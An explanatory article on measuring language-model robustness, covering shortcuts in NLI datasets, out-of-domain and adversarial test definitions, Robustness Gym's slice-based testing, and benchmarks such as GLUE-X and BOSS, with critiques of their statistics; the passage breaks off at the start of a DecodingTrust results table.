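# Testing how robust language models are to out-of-domain inputs and adversarial attacks

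## What a robustness test measures

A robustness test measures how well a language model maintains its performance when its inputs change in ways that should not make it fail. The test might replace film reviews with hotel reviews, introduce a typo, rephrase a question, or use a sentence written to make the model fail. Each of these changes measures something different, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

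In an ordinary test, researchers collect examples with correct answers (labels), train a model on most of them and hold the rest back. The model's accuracy on the held-back, unaltered examples is its clean accuracy. This supports predictions only about new examples from the same source, or in statistical terms, the same distribution. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from image recognition, in which models trained on black-and-white handwritten digits get more than 99% of the matching test images right, but under 75% of coloured digits and digits from street number plates.

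### Natural language inference and a shortcut

With text the trouble can sit inside the test set itself, where a high score hides it. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first one, the premise. The people who wrote hypotheses for SNLI, a large NLI dataset, saw this example in their instructions, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

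- **Entailment** (the hypothesis is definitely true, given the premise): "There are animals outdoors."
- **Neutral** (it might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Contradiction** (it is definitely not true): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The writers were crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Each read a premise and wrote one hypothesis per label. Many wrote contradictions by adding a negation, which is quick. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Such habits leave a pattern across hundreds of thousands of items. In a training split of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521 combine an entailment label with "nobody", "no", "never" or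 "nothing" in the text. A model that learns to answer "contradiction" whenever "never" appears will usually be right on this data. But if the premise says that a shop closes at six every evening and the hypothesis says that it never stays open until midnight, the model will answer "contradiction" when the correct label is entailment. A surface cue that lets a model find the answer without the intended reasoning is called a shortcut.

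Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%, and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where that baseline gives 35.4%. Negation explains only part of this, since even the words most strongly associated with contradiction each appear in fewer than 8% of contradictions. Vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" also help the classifier, as does length, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long.

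That experiment shows that the cues exist, but not that serious NLI models use them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those the premise-blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three strong models of the day scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may come from items that are hard for ordinary reasons. The model was also doing more than spotting cues, since 72.7% is still twice the score expected from guessing. But its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it could infer.

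### GLUE and how fast models outgrew it

Much of the work on robustness starts from *GLUE*, a collection of nine existing English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined under a single average score, with a public leaderboard. Five of the nine tasks recur throughout the robustness literature. The human scores below come from *Human vs. Muppet*, in which Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items.

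| Task | What the model decides | Source of the text | Labels | Chance accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence is positive or negative | Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 97.8% |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | The website Quora | 2 | 50% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Ten sources, among them speech, fiction and government reports | 3 | 33.3% | 92.0% (familiar sources), 92.8% (new sources) |
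| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | Wikipedia | 2 | 50% | 91.2% |
| RTE | Whether a text entails a hypothesis or not | News and Wikipedia | 2 | 50% | 93.6% |

MNLI is GLUE's name for MultiNLI. The chance column matters when comparing tasks, because a score of 55% is well above chance on MNLI but barely above it on RTE. For QQP, 50% is too low a baseline. In that dataset, 63% of the pairs are not equivalent, so a model that always answers "different" would score about 63% on data with the same mix.

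The QQP and MNLI rows deserve some suspicion. On QQP, the language model BERT scored 89.3%, well above the human figure, but Nangia and Bowman found it difficult to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. BERT could learn the labellers' conventions from 364,000 training examples, while the crowd workers had only 20, so its higher score is weak evidence that it reads better than people do. MNLI already contains a modest out-of-domain test, since half of it uses kinds of text absent from the training data. BERT lost less than a point on that half (86.7% to 85.9%). The premise-blind classifier also lost little, scoring 52.3%, because crowd workers had written both halves in the same way and the shortcut still worked in the new genres.

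The 2018 GLUE paper concluded that "solving GLUE is beyond the capabilities of current models and methods"; its best baseline averaged 70.0. By 24 May 2019 the top score was 83.9, below Nangia and Bowman's human estimate of 87.1, and by early July it was 88.4 (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019, *SuperGLUE*). The human estimate was conservative, since it came from people with hardly any training, but GLUE still had little room left for measuring progress. Models remained well below humans on GLUE's diagnostic set, which consists of NLI pairs that experts built around particular features of language, such as double negation. They scored 0.42 and humans 0.80 on a correlation scale where perfect labelling earns 1 and guessing earns 0.

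SuperGLUE, the replacement, kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added harder ones. It did not stay difficult for much longer than GLUE had. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives a top score of 90.3, above the human baseline of 89.8. This pattern is now common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the best score anyone has observed. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in the scores, and they found high or very high saturation on 29. Saturation can be good news if the test is valid and models have mastered the task, but it can also hide real differences between models, including differences in robustness. A robustness test usually keeps the task and changes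 the inputs, rather than adding harder tasks as SuperGLUE did.

### Three questions with one name

Some definitions of robustness take in nearly everything. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to maintain performance, consistency and reliability across a wide range of prompts, a prompt being the text a user gives the model. Another survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), treats it as "not a monolithic property" but a set of related capabilities. For testing, the separate view is more useful, because each capability needs its own data and its own arithmetic. Current test suites tend to work that way: *aiXamine* (2026) has one service for adversarial robustness and another for out-of-distribution robustness. (It has a further one for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into unsafe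 behaviour. That is a question about refusing, not about getting the answer right.)

**Average performance on out-of-domain data.** Here the tester asks how often the model errs, on average, across sources of text other than the one it learned from. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, write this as a goal for training, the search for the model with the lowest value. For a finished model the search drops out and leaves

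$$R_{\text{OOD}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D^{e}}\; \ell(f(x), y)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label and $f(x)$ is the model's answer. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for error; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Each $e$ is a domain, such as hotel reviews or medical notes, and $D^{e}$ is the distribution of labelled examples in that domain. $Q$ is a distribution over domains, which sets how much each one counts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average over". The formula averages the loss within each domain and then across domains. With the 0-or-1 loss, the result is an error rate.

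Nobody knows $Q$. In practice the tester picks a few datasets and averages over those, so the result depends on the choice.

**Worst-case performance against an adversary.** Now someone is trying to make the model fail, and for each input picks the change that does most damage:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)}\; \ell(f(x+\delta), y)$$

$D$ is the distribution of the original test items. A perturbation $\delta$ is one change to the input, $x+\delta$ is the changed input, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the test allows for $x$. The label $y$ stays the same because an allowed change must not alter the right answer. The formula takes the highest loss among the allowed changes for each item, then averages over items. Wang, Hu and colleagues define the allowed set as every $\delta$ no larger than a small bound $\epsilon$. That suits images, where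 $\delta$ is a slight shift in pixel values. Words can't be shifted by small numerical amounts, and for text, as Gokhale and colleagues explain, the bound instead limits edits to swapping, inserting or deleting a few characters or words.

The maximum also can't be computed exactly, except for very small sets of edits. An attack program tries only some of the allowed edits, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. When an attack fails, the model may still be vulnerable to edits the program didn't try.

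Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, argue that the average case is "much less interesting" than the worst case for models in critical systems that deal with people. Whether this is true depends on who writes the model's inputs. The author of a fake news story has a strong reason to look for wording that a detector will miss, while hotel guests gain nothing by writing reviews that a classifier will mislabel.

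**Stability under harmless rewording.** The tester phrases the same request in several ordinary ways and measures how much the answers or scores change. This requires neither an adversary nor a new domain. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45.48 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, and reports that paraphrasing can change which of several models scores best. Unlike the other two, stability can be measured without correct labels, by comparing a model's answers with one another, so a model that always replies "positive" counts as perfectly stable.

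### How the answers come apart

In an invented example, two models classify reviews as positive or negative. Both learned from film reviews and label four new ones correctly, so they have the same clean accuracy. The robustness test adds four hotel reviews and four reviews of bus services. It also lets an adversary add one of four possible single-character typos to each film review, none of which would confuse a human reader.

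Model A labels all the hotel and bus reviews correctly, so its out-of-domain loss is 0. But for each film review, one of the four typos flips the model's answer. The adversary always picks that typo, so the worst-case loss is 1, the highest possible. If a tester chose typos at random, model A would label three in four film reviews correctly on average.

Model B corrects spelling before classifying, so no typo on the list affects it, and its worst-case loss is 0. But it learned from film reviews that "predictable" is a complaint, and bus passengers don't use the word that way. It gets two of the four hotel reviews and three of the four bus reviews wrong, so its out-of-domain loss is (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

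The same change to training can improve a model's accuracy on out-of-domain inputs and reduce it on adversarial ones. Gokhale and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI in five ways, one of which removed the 90% of examples that simple classifiers found easiest, in the hope of removing shortcuts. The filtered model had the highest average accuracy on out-of-domain data, 65.75% compared with 61.74% for ordinary training. It had the lowest accuracy on SNLI items altered by ready-made edits such as swapped characters, 64.25% compared with 79.65% for ordinary training. They conclude that filtering significantly harms adversarial robustness.

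The clean scores make that reading doubtful. The filtered model got only 62.6% of unaltered SNLI items right, so the edits did not lower its score, while the ordinary model fell about ten points from 89.6%. Filtering reduced accuracy on SNLI generally. Ready-made edits also don't test the worst case. When an attack program searched for an edit that would fool each model, it needed about 51 tries against the filtered model and 54 against the ordinary one, a small difference. A score on changed inputs is hard to interpret without the score on the original ones, so measures such as effective robustness take clean accuracy into account.

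Researchers have not settled whether robustness to out-of-domain inputs and robustness to adversarial attacks tend to occur together. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) reports no correlation for one older model, a negative correlation for a second and a positive one for a third. Its out-of-domain sets held 300 and 100 items, too few to support strong conclusions.

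### Four resources

Four different kinds of resource come up often in this work. Robustness Gym is a software toolkit for assembling several types of robustness test and running them on a model. ANLI (Adversarial NLI) is a dataset of NLI examples that people wrote over three rounds to fool the strong models of the time. Dynabench is a web platform where people write examples that a chosen model gets wrong and other people check that the examples are fair. AdvGLUE is a benchmark of items from the five GLUE tasks in the table, altered using 14 attack methods and then checked by people.

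Only AdvGLUE fits the worst-case formula closely, since most of its items begin as an existing $x$ that an attack then changes. ANLI's writers composed their hypotheses from scratch, so ANLI gives an error rate but no drop from an unaltered version.

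## Choosing which tests to run, with Robustness Gym

Someone testing a language model has far more tests to choose from than time to run them. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) presents a testing toolkit and advises on which tests to run first. The software is now dated, but the advice and the classification of tests behind it are still useful.

Few developers seemed to test their models widely, or at least few reported doing so. Robustness Gym surveyed all 3,301 models on the Hugging Face website in September 2020. Only 197 of them, or 6.0%, had a model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a published model) with any information about evaluation.

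### What the tester has to decide

The first consideration in choosing tests is the task, because earlier research may already have found where models fail at it. For NLI, Goel and colleagues point to negation as a known weakness. The form of the task also rules out some tests. For example, a test based on how many words two texts share can't be used on a task with only one text, such as labelling a review as positive or negative.

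The next consideration is the tester's goal. To test generalization, or how well the model handles inputs unlike its training data, the tester can start with a dataset from another source or one built to defeat a known shortcut. HANS, for example, is an NLI dataset aimed at models that rely on the words a premise and hypothesis share. To look for bias, the tester can compare results on texts that mention different groups of people. To test security, the tester should use adversarial attacks, since a spammer will keep rewording a message until it gets past the filter.

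Limited resources rule out some of these. Splitting existing results by topic or length takes almost no extra computing, because the tester reuses predictions the model has already made. An attack has to query the model again after each edit. At about 50 tries per item, as in Gokhale and colleagues' experiment, attacking 10,000 test items would take roughly half a million queries instead of 10,000. Some attacks also need access to the model's internal calculations, which a tester who reaches the model only through a company's website or programming interface won't have. Writing new test items takes people's time, and in a field such as medicine it may require experts.

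Testers can also use earlier results to choose the next tests. Goel and colleagues suggest starting with easy, general tests on large groups of items, then moving to harder and narrower ones where the model looks weak. They advise keeping the old tests and rerunning them whenever the model changes, as programmers do with software, in case an update has broken something that used to work.

This is sensible advice, but Goel and colleagues did not test whether people who follow it find more faults. They write that there is no "silver bullet" and offer the scheme as a starting point for research.

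### Four kinds of test

In Robustness Gym, a slice is any set of test items grouped or made to probe one weakness. There are four ways to make one. The film-review examples in this table come from Goel and colleagues.

| Kind | How the tester makes the slice | Example | Where the correct labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Picks out some of the existing items | Reviews of fewer than 50 words | The original dataset |
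| Transformation | Changes the items by a fixed rule | Synonyms in place of some words | The original dataset, on the assumption that the change has not affected them |
| Attack | Looks for a change that makes this particular model fail | "aaaabbbb" at the end of a review, if that makes the model misclassify it | The original dataset, on the same assumption |
| Evaluation set | Takes another dataset or writes new items | New reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist | Whoever made the new items |

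Three of these correspond roughly to the questions about robustness in the previous section. An evaluation set from a new source helps to estimate average performance on out-of-domain data, an attack is a search for the worst case, and a transformation such as paraphrasing can measure stability under harmless rewording. A subpopulation is different because its items come unaltered from the same source as the rest of the test set. Testing on it shows weaknesses that the average hides. For example, a model with 90% accuracy overall might have only 70% on short reviews, which matters a great deal if its users mostly write short reviews.

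### From a dataset to a report

Most tools of the time handled only some of the four kinds, so a tester who wanted all of them had to combine several programs. Robustness Gym replaces this with a sequence of four components, all written in Python.

The first, CachedOperation, computes extra information about each item, such as how a sentence splits into words or which people and places it mentions. This can be slow, so the program does it once and stores the result with the item. The second, SliceBuilder, uses the items and the stored information to make slices. It also records which items belong to which slice, since one item can belong to several. The third, TestBench, keeps a collection of slices under a version number and records how each slice was made, so that another team can repeat the test. The fourth produces a Robustness Report, which lists the model's results on every slice.

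The simplest slices need only a list of words. To find NLI items that mention women, the tester creates a filter with `HasPhrase(['her', 'she'])` and applies it to the hypotheses in SNLI. To test for gender bias, the tester also needs a slice for "his" and "he", but the sentences in the two slices will differ in more than their pronouns. A transformation that changes the pronouns within the same sentences gives a cleaner comparison.

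In another of Goel and colleagues' examples, the tester suspects that a model predicts entailment when the premise and hypothesis are of similar length. The tester writes a short function that gives each pair a score:

$$d = |\text{words in hypothesis} - \text{words in premise}|$$

For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", the score is |4 − 7| = 3. SliceBuilder ranks all the pairs by score and keeps the top 10%, where the lengths differ most. If the suspicion is right, the model should miss some true entailments there. The same shortcut would also lead the model to predict entailment wrongly for pairs of similar length, which are at the bottom of the ranking. It would therefore be better to make slices from both the top and the bottom 10%, which the software allows, and compare how often the model predicts entailment with how often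 entailment is the correct label in each slice.

Goel and colleagues also publish a full report for a version of BERT trained on SNLI. Some of its results are below.

| Slice | Kind | Items (approx.) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SNLI test items | Evaluation set | 9,840 | 90.9% |
| Hypothesis contains a negation | Subpopulation | 109 | 90.8% |
| Premise contains a negation | Subpopulation | 39 | 79.5% |
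| Keyboard typing errors | Transformation | 9,140 | 65.8% |
| Words replaced by an attack called BAE | Attack | 2,920 | 80.3% |

Typing errors hurt the model's performance most, possibly by making it predict contradiction too often. In the report, the model labels 44% of the misspelled pairs as contradictions, although only 33% are.

The score for negation in the hypothesis almost equals the overall score, but this is weak evidence that the model handles negation well. In this slice, 61% of the items are contradictions, so a model that relies on SNLI's negation shortcut will do well. Negated hypotheses that the premise entails could reveal this reliance, but the slice has only about 24 of them. Filtering a dataset can't add missing examples, which is one reason to use a purpose-built evaluation set such as HANS.

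The attack slice also has a higher share of neutral items than the full test set (58% compared with 33%), so some of the fall in accuracy from 90.9% to 80.3% may come from this different mix. Accuracy on the same items before the attack would be a fairer baseline.

### The Salesforce case study

Goel and colleagues tried the method on Salesforce's commercial Einstein sentiment model in a three-hour online session with a member of the team that built it. The team supplied its evaluation data and let the researchers send inputs to the model, but not see its internal workings. The test ran on a laptop without a graphics processor.

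The team was mainly concerned about bias, so the session began with slices of texts containing words for identity groups. On nine such words, the model did no worse than its average. On slices based on topic words, performance fell by up to 18%. Next, the researchers applied four transformations that imitated typing errors and paraphrased the text, and performance fell by 6%. On an open-source sentiment dataset, it fell by 5%. Altogether they tested 172 subpopulations and found 12 on which performance "degraded significantly".

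The 18% is the largest drop among many slices, while the 5% comes from a single dataset, so these percentages do not show that unusual topics are a bigger problem for the model than typing errors or new data. Even if the model were equally good on every topic, some slices would contain more hard reviews by chance, and the worst of 172 results would look bad.

The team member rated Robustness Gym highly for ease of use, though one of its developers operated it throughout the session. The team member also rated attacks 5 out of 5 for usefulness, but the session as described included none. The study shows that a few hours and a laptop are enough for a broad first search, but it is much weaker evidence that the 12 slices were real weaknesses.

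### How many weak slices are real?

Researchers often decide whether a difference is more than chance by using a 5% significance level. For a slice, this means flagging a drop only if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the model is really no worse on such items. For one slice chosen in advance, this gives a 5% risk of a false alarm. For many slices the false alarms add up, a problem that statisticians call multiple comparisons. With 172 slices and no real weaknesses, the expected number of false alarms is

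$$172 \times 0.05 = 8.6$$

If the slices were independent, 12 or more false alarms would occur about 15% of the time. Real slices overlap, because one review can mention several topics. Overlap does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them tend to occur together, so 12 would be even less surprising.

Goel and colleagues may not have used the 5% level, since they name no significance test, threshold, or correction for the number of slices. At a threshold of 0.1%, chance alone would produce about 0.2 false alarms, so 12 flagged slices would be strong evidence. The example code in Robustness Gym's walkthrough doesn't show which threshold they used, because it computes the share of correct answers in each slice without a margin of error.

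They also leave out the size of the slices in the Salesforce study, which makes the 18% hard to judge. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every topic, and each slice has 20 reviews. The chance of six or more errors in a slice is about 1.1%, so about two of 172 slices would show accuracy of 70% or lower, a drop of at least 20 points, by chance. With 200 reviews per slice, a drop that large would almost never happen by chance.

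The SNLI report has the same problem on a smaller scale. The model scored 79.5% on the 39 items with a negation in the premise, which is eight mistakes. At its overall error rate, it would make eight or more about 2% of the time. But the report covers nine subpopulations, and the chance that at least one of nine independent slices gives a result this unlikely is about 18%. A tester could take the 2% at face value as evidence of a weakness only if they had suspected negation in the premise before looking at the results, rather than picking the lowest number from the list.

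One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of slices. For 172 slices, a 5% level becomes about 0.03%, which keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%. However, tests this strict will often miss real but moderate weaknesses, especially in small slices. If there is enough data, it may be better to use half of it to find slices that look weak and the other half to test only those slices. Retesting twelve suspect slices at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false alarms on average, even if none of the weaknesses were real.

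### Entity linking and summarization

Goel and colleagues also used the toolkit for two research studies, with many more test items. The first was on entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right Wikipedia entry. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first "Lincoln" is a car company and the second is a city in Nebraska. The researchers compared services sold by Google, Microsoft and Amazon with three research systems and a baseline that always chooses the most popular entity with that name.

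On 100,000 names from Wikipedia sentences, the research system Bootleg found the right entry most often. It was 12 points ahead of Microsoft, which was more than 16 points ahead of the other two commercial services. All the systems did much worse on rare entities than on common ones. Google beat Microsoft by more than 11 points on the most popular names, despite its lower overall score. On a second dataset, AIDA, the simple baseline outscored all the commercial services, by 1.7 points. The baseline and the commercial services also made similar errors, which supports Goel and colleagues' conclusion that the services tended to return the popular answer instead of using the context.

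The slices for the Wikipedia test come from the paper that introduced Bootleg, and Christopher Ré is an author of both that paper and Robustness Gym. Goel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this choice of slices may partly explain why Bootleg looked the most robust. The overall ranking depends less on the slices, and Bootleg also came first on AIDA.

On AIDA, Microsoft scored 66.0% on sentences in which all the names to be linked were capitalized and 35.7% on sentences in which none were; Google scored 54.1% and 38.2%. These gaps are large, but the two groups contain different sentences, which may differ in other ways too. Removing the capitals from the first group and testing it again would show how much of the gap is due to capitalization.

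The summarization study covers seven models and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Here the slices depend on the reference summary, the human-written one against which the tester scores the model's. For an article $A$ and a reference summary $S$, two of the measures are

$$\text{abstractiveness}(A,S) = 1 - \text{share of } S \text{ that also appears in } A$$

$$\text{distillation}(A,S) = 1 - \text{share of } A \text{ that also appears in } S$$

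where the shares count matching words or short sequences of words. If 15 of the 20 words in a reference summary also appear in the article, abstractiveness by single words is 0.25. A high value means that the person who wrote the summary rephrased a lot, and high distillation means that the person left a lot out.

All seven models scored lowest on the most distilled articles. They also did poorly on the most abstractive ones, where T5, which composes its own sentences, and LEAD-3, which copies the article's first three sentences, both fell 9 points below their overall scores. Goel and colleagues found it surprising that such different methods failed on the same articles.

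The scoring method, ROUGE-1, probably explains part of this. It counts the words that a model's summary shares with the reference. In the most abstractive slice, the references by definition share few words with the articles, so a summary that keeps to the article's wording will score badly even if it is accurate and well written. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that current metrics may miss real differences between models. A slice based on where the information sits in the article is less affected by this problem, and the models did differ there. Those that copy sentences scored at least 9 points higher when the reference drew on the start of the article than when it drew on later parts. For PEGASUS, which writes its own sentences, the gap was 5.9 points.

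### When a transformation changes the answer

A drop in performance after a transformation shows a weakness in the model only if the original labels are still correct, and automatic edits often make them wrong. TextAttack, a toolkit that Robustness Gym uses for its attacks, can replace words with others that a computer model of word meaning treats as similar. TextAttack's documentation applies this to the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Some results are fine, such as the one ending in "I do not comprehend", but others replace "cannot" with "notable" or "significant", which destroys the meaning.

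In NLI, a single word can decide the label. Take the premise "The museum cannot open on Mondays" and the hypothesis "The museum is closed on Mondays", with the label entailment. If a program replaces "cannot" with "can", the hypothesis no longer follows. A tester who keeps the old label will then mark a model wrong for answering correctly.

Errors of this kind can be as large as the effects that testers are trying to measure. If a model answers every original and altered item correctly, but the alterations change the correct answer in 6% of items and the original answers are still used for scoring, its score falls by 6 points. Typing errors and paraphrases caused a drop of about that size in the Salesforce study, and Goel and colleagues don't describe checking the altered texts. Most of that drop may well be real, because typing errors seldom reverse a meaning, but paraphrases are more likely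 to. A tester could read a random sample of 100 altered items to estimate roughly how often the correct answer has changed.

### Which tools testers can use in 2026

Robustness Gym is no longer a practical choice. Safety CLI's version-tracking page, *Robustnessgym*, lists the latest release as 30 September 2021. A late 2024 listing from Ecosyste.ms, *robustness-gym/robustness-gym issues and pull requests*, shows that users' complaints about being unable to load the package were still open. Testers can easily select subpopulations without it, since a few lines of ordinary data-analysis code will pick out items by length or keyword.

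*Beyond Accuracy* (2021) describes CheckList, a tool for writing evaluation sets from templates. A tester might write the template "I {negation} {positive verb} this film" and fill the gaps to get "I don't love this film", "I never enjoyed this film" and so on. The tester knows that all of these are negative, so the labels are much more reliable than those of automatically altered text. However, templates produce short, similar sentences and test only what the tester has thought of. CheckList has also had little recent work. The latest package dates from May 2021, according to DepScope's *checklist*, and Ecosyste.ms' *Beyond Accuracy* shows no change to the code between January 2024 and April 2025.

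TextFlint, another toolkit from 2021, resembles Robustness Gym in combining subpopulations, transformations and attacks, and adds transformations designed for particular tasks.

Of these tools, TextAttack is the most clearly maintained, with version 0.3.11 released in August 2026. It can run many published attacks, and it can alter a prompt in several ways and collect a language model's answer to each version. However, its attacks on classifiers require a score for every possible label. A chat model normally replies in text, so the tester has to write extra code to turn the replies into scores, or use only the prompt alterations.

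Much current testing relies on fixed collections of tests that require only the model's answers. *aiXamine*, for example, applies 46 tests to more than 120 models. It tests adversarial robustness with AdvGLUE and a successor, AdvGLUE++, and out-of-distribution robustness with sentiment items rewritten in other styles. Newer benchmarks such as Brittlebench focus on how prompts are worded. A fixed collection makes it easy to compare models, but someone else has chosen the tests, and the choice affects the ranking. When the *aiXamine* team changed the weight given to each area of testing, models stayed in the same broad tiers, but their order within a tier changed. A company that wants to label hotel reviews would still need to add tests on hotel reviews.

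## Testing on text from other domains

Testing whether a film-review classifier also works on hotel reviews requires hotel reviews with correct labels. The task and the set of labels should be the same as in training, while the source, style or period of the text should differ. If the set of labels also changes, a lower score may mean only that the model learned a different task.

### Choosing the data

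Two datasets for the same task often use different labels, so testers have to convert one set of labels to the other. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) needed two sentiment labels for Amazon reviews, so they counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and left out three-star reviews. The NLI dataset HANS has only the labels entailment and non-entailment, so they counted a model's predictions of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment.

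The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. GLUE's CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested CoLA models on items from high-school English exams, such as "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." The correct label is "unacceptable", but mainly because "there isn't" doesn't fit with "Yes". A model that learned to judge single sentences may miss this, and such an error is weak evidence of how well the model handles a new source of text.

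The tester also needs evidence that the new text differs from the training text. Yang and colleagues measured how many words each pair of datasets shares. They also computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the datasets by meaning. For this, the language model RoBERTa turns each text into a list of numbers, and a function $k$ gives the similarity of two lists. If $\bar{k}(X,Y)$ is the average similarity between a text from dataset $X$ and a text from dataset $Y$, then

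$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

Suppose that film reviews have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, hotel reviews 0.7, and film reviews 0.5 to hotel reviews. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. For two samples from the same source, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to 0. A large value shows that the texts differ, but they may differ in ways that make the task no harder.

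### GLUE-X

GLUE-X keeps GLUE's training data for eight tasks and adds 15 test datasets, nearly all of which already existed. This table compares the scores of ELECTRA-large, the model with the highest average, with those of people who saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset before labelling examples from the added datasets.

| Training data | New test data | Model, original data | Model, new data | People, new data |
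|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews | 97.3 | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| MNLI | MNLI's unfamiliar genres, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| QNLI | NewsQA | 93.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| RTE | SciTail, HANS | 88.5 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | QQP, Twitter | 92.6 | 70.0 | 79.3 |
| QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 89.8 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | SICK | 88.1 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
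| CoLA (grammar) | English exams | 74.3 | 37.9 | 59.0 |
| **Average** | | **89.2** | **74.6** | **80.1** |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models perform well below people on unfamiliar data. The average scores support this, but nearly half of the 5.5-point gap comes from CoLA, the task where the new labels may not mean quite the same thing as the old ones. Yang and colleagues also describe the human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP as provisional. On sentiment, the model's score fell by less than three points and was still higher than the human score.

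### BOSS and the choice of harder datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) object in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that the GLUE-X team chose datasets mainly for their popularity. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks. For each task, they picked a large, varied dataset for training and three others for testing, using similarity scores to check that the datasets were clearly different. They also required the test datasets to be difficult for models.

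The next table covers four of the five tasks. The small models are versions of T5 and DeBERTa that were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task. GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned and had only a few examples from the training dataset in its prompt.

| Task | Training dataset | New test datasets | Small model, original / new | GPT-3.5, original / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 90.9 / 57.5 | 87.8 / 72.5 |
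| NLI | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 89.4 / 45.5 | 68.1 / 49.5 |
| Finding names in text | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 79.9 / 54.2 | 40.2 / 43.7 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 93.1 / 50.8 | 82.8 / 55.1 |

(Scores for new data are averages over the three test datasets.)

The small models did better than GPT-3.5 on the original data for every task, but GPT-3.5 did better on the new data, except at finding names. Yuan and colleagues also tried five training methods meant to make small models more robust, and only FreeLB improved scores on more than half of the datasets.

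Accuracy drops much more in BOSS than in GLUE-X, even for the same model. On sentiment, T5-base fell from 94.5% to 93.5% in GLUE-X and from 90.9% to 57.5% in BOSS. The comparison is rough because the model was trained on different reviews in the two tests, but the choice of test data clearly has a large effect. Selecting datasets because models do poorly on them naturally produces large drops, so BOSS is better for comparing models than for estimating how much accuracy a model will lose on a typical new source.

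Some of the BOSS datasets test more than a change of domain. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists BOSS as an out-of-domain benchmark, but notes that DynaSent's makers used adversarial methods to create examples that models would misclassify. ANLI and AdversarialQA were created in a similar way. A low score on any of these datasets may have little to do with unfamiliar topics or styles.

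An uneven mix of labels can also make scores misleading. On ContractNLI, which consists of legal contracts, the fine-tuned T5-base scored 37.1%. Two larger models that had no training on MNLI, T0-3B and T5-3B, both scored 46.29%, probably because they gave every item the same label. If so, the fine-tuned model did worse than a program that ignores the text, even though it scored above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels at random.

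### DecodingTrust's altered styles

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, creates unfamiliar text by rewriting the 872 SST-2 development sentences. OpenAI had not disclosed the models' training data, so the paper could not identify which existing datasets were new to them. Some versions change single words, such as "do" to "doth". Others use a paraphrasing program to rewrite the whole sentence in the style of a tweet, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry. The program either always picks the most likely word or, in a freer setting, follows the target style more closely.

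| Version of the sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 94.4% |
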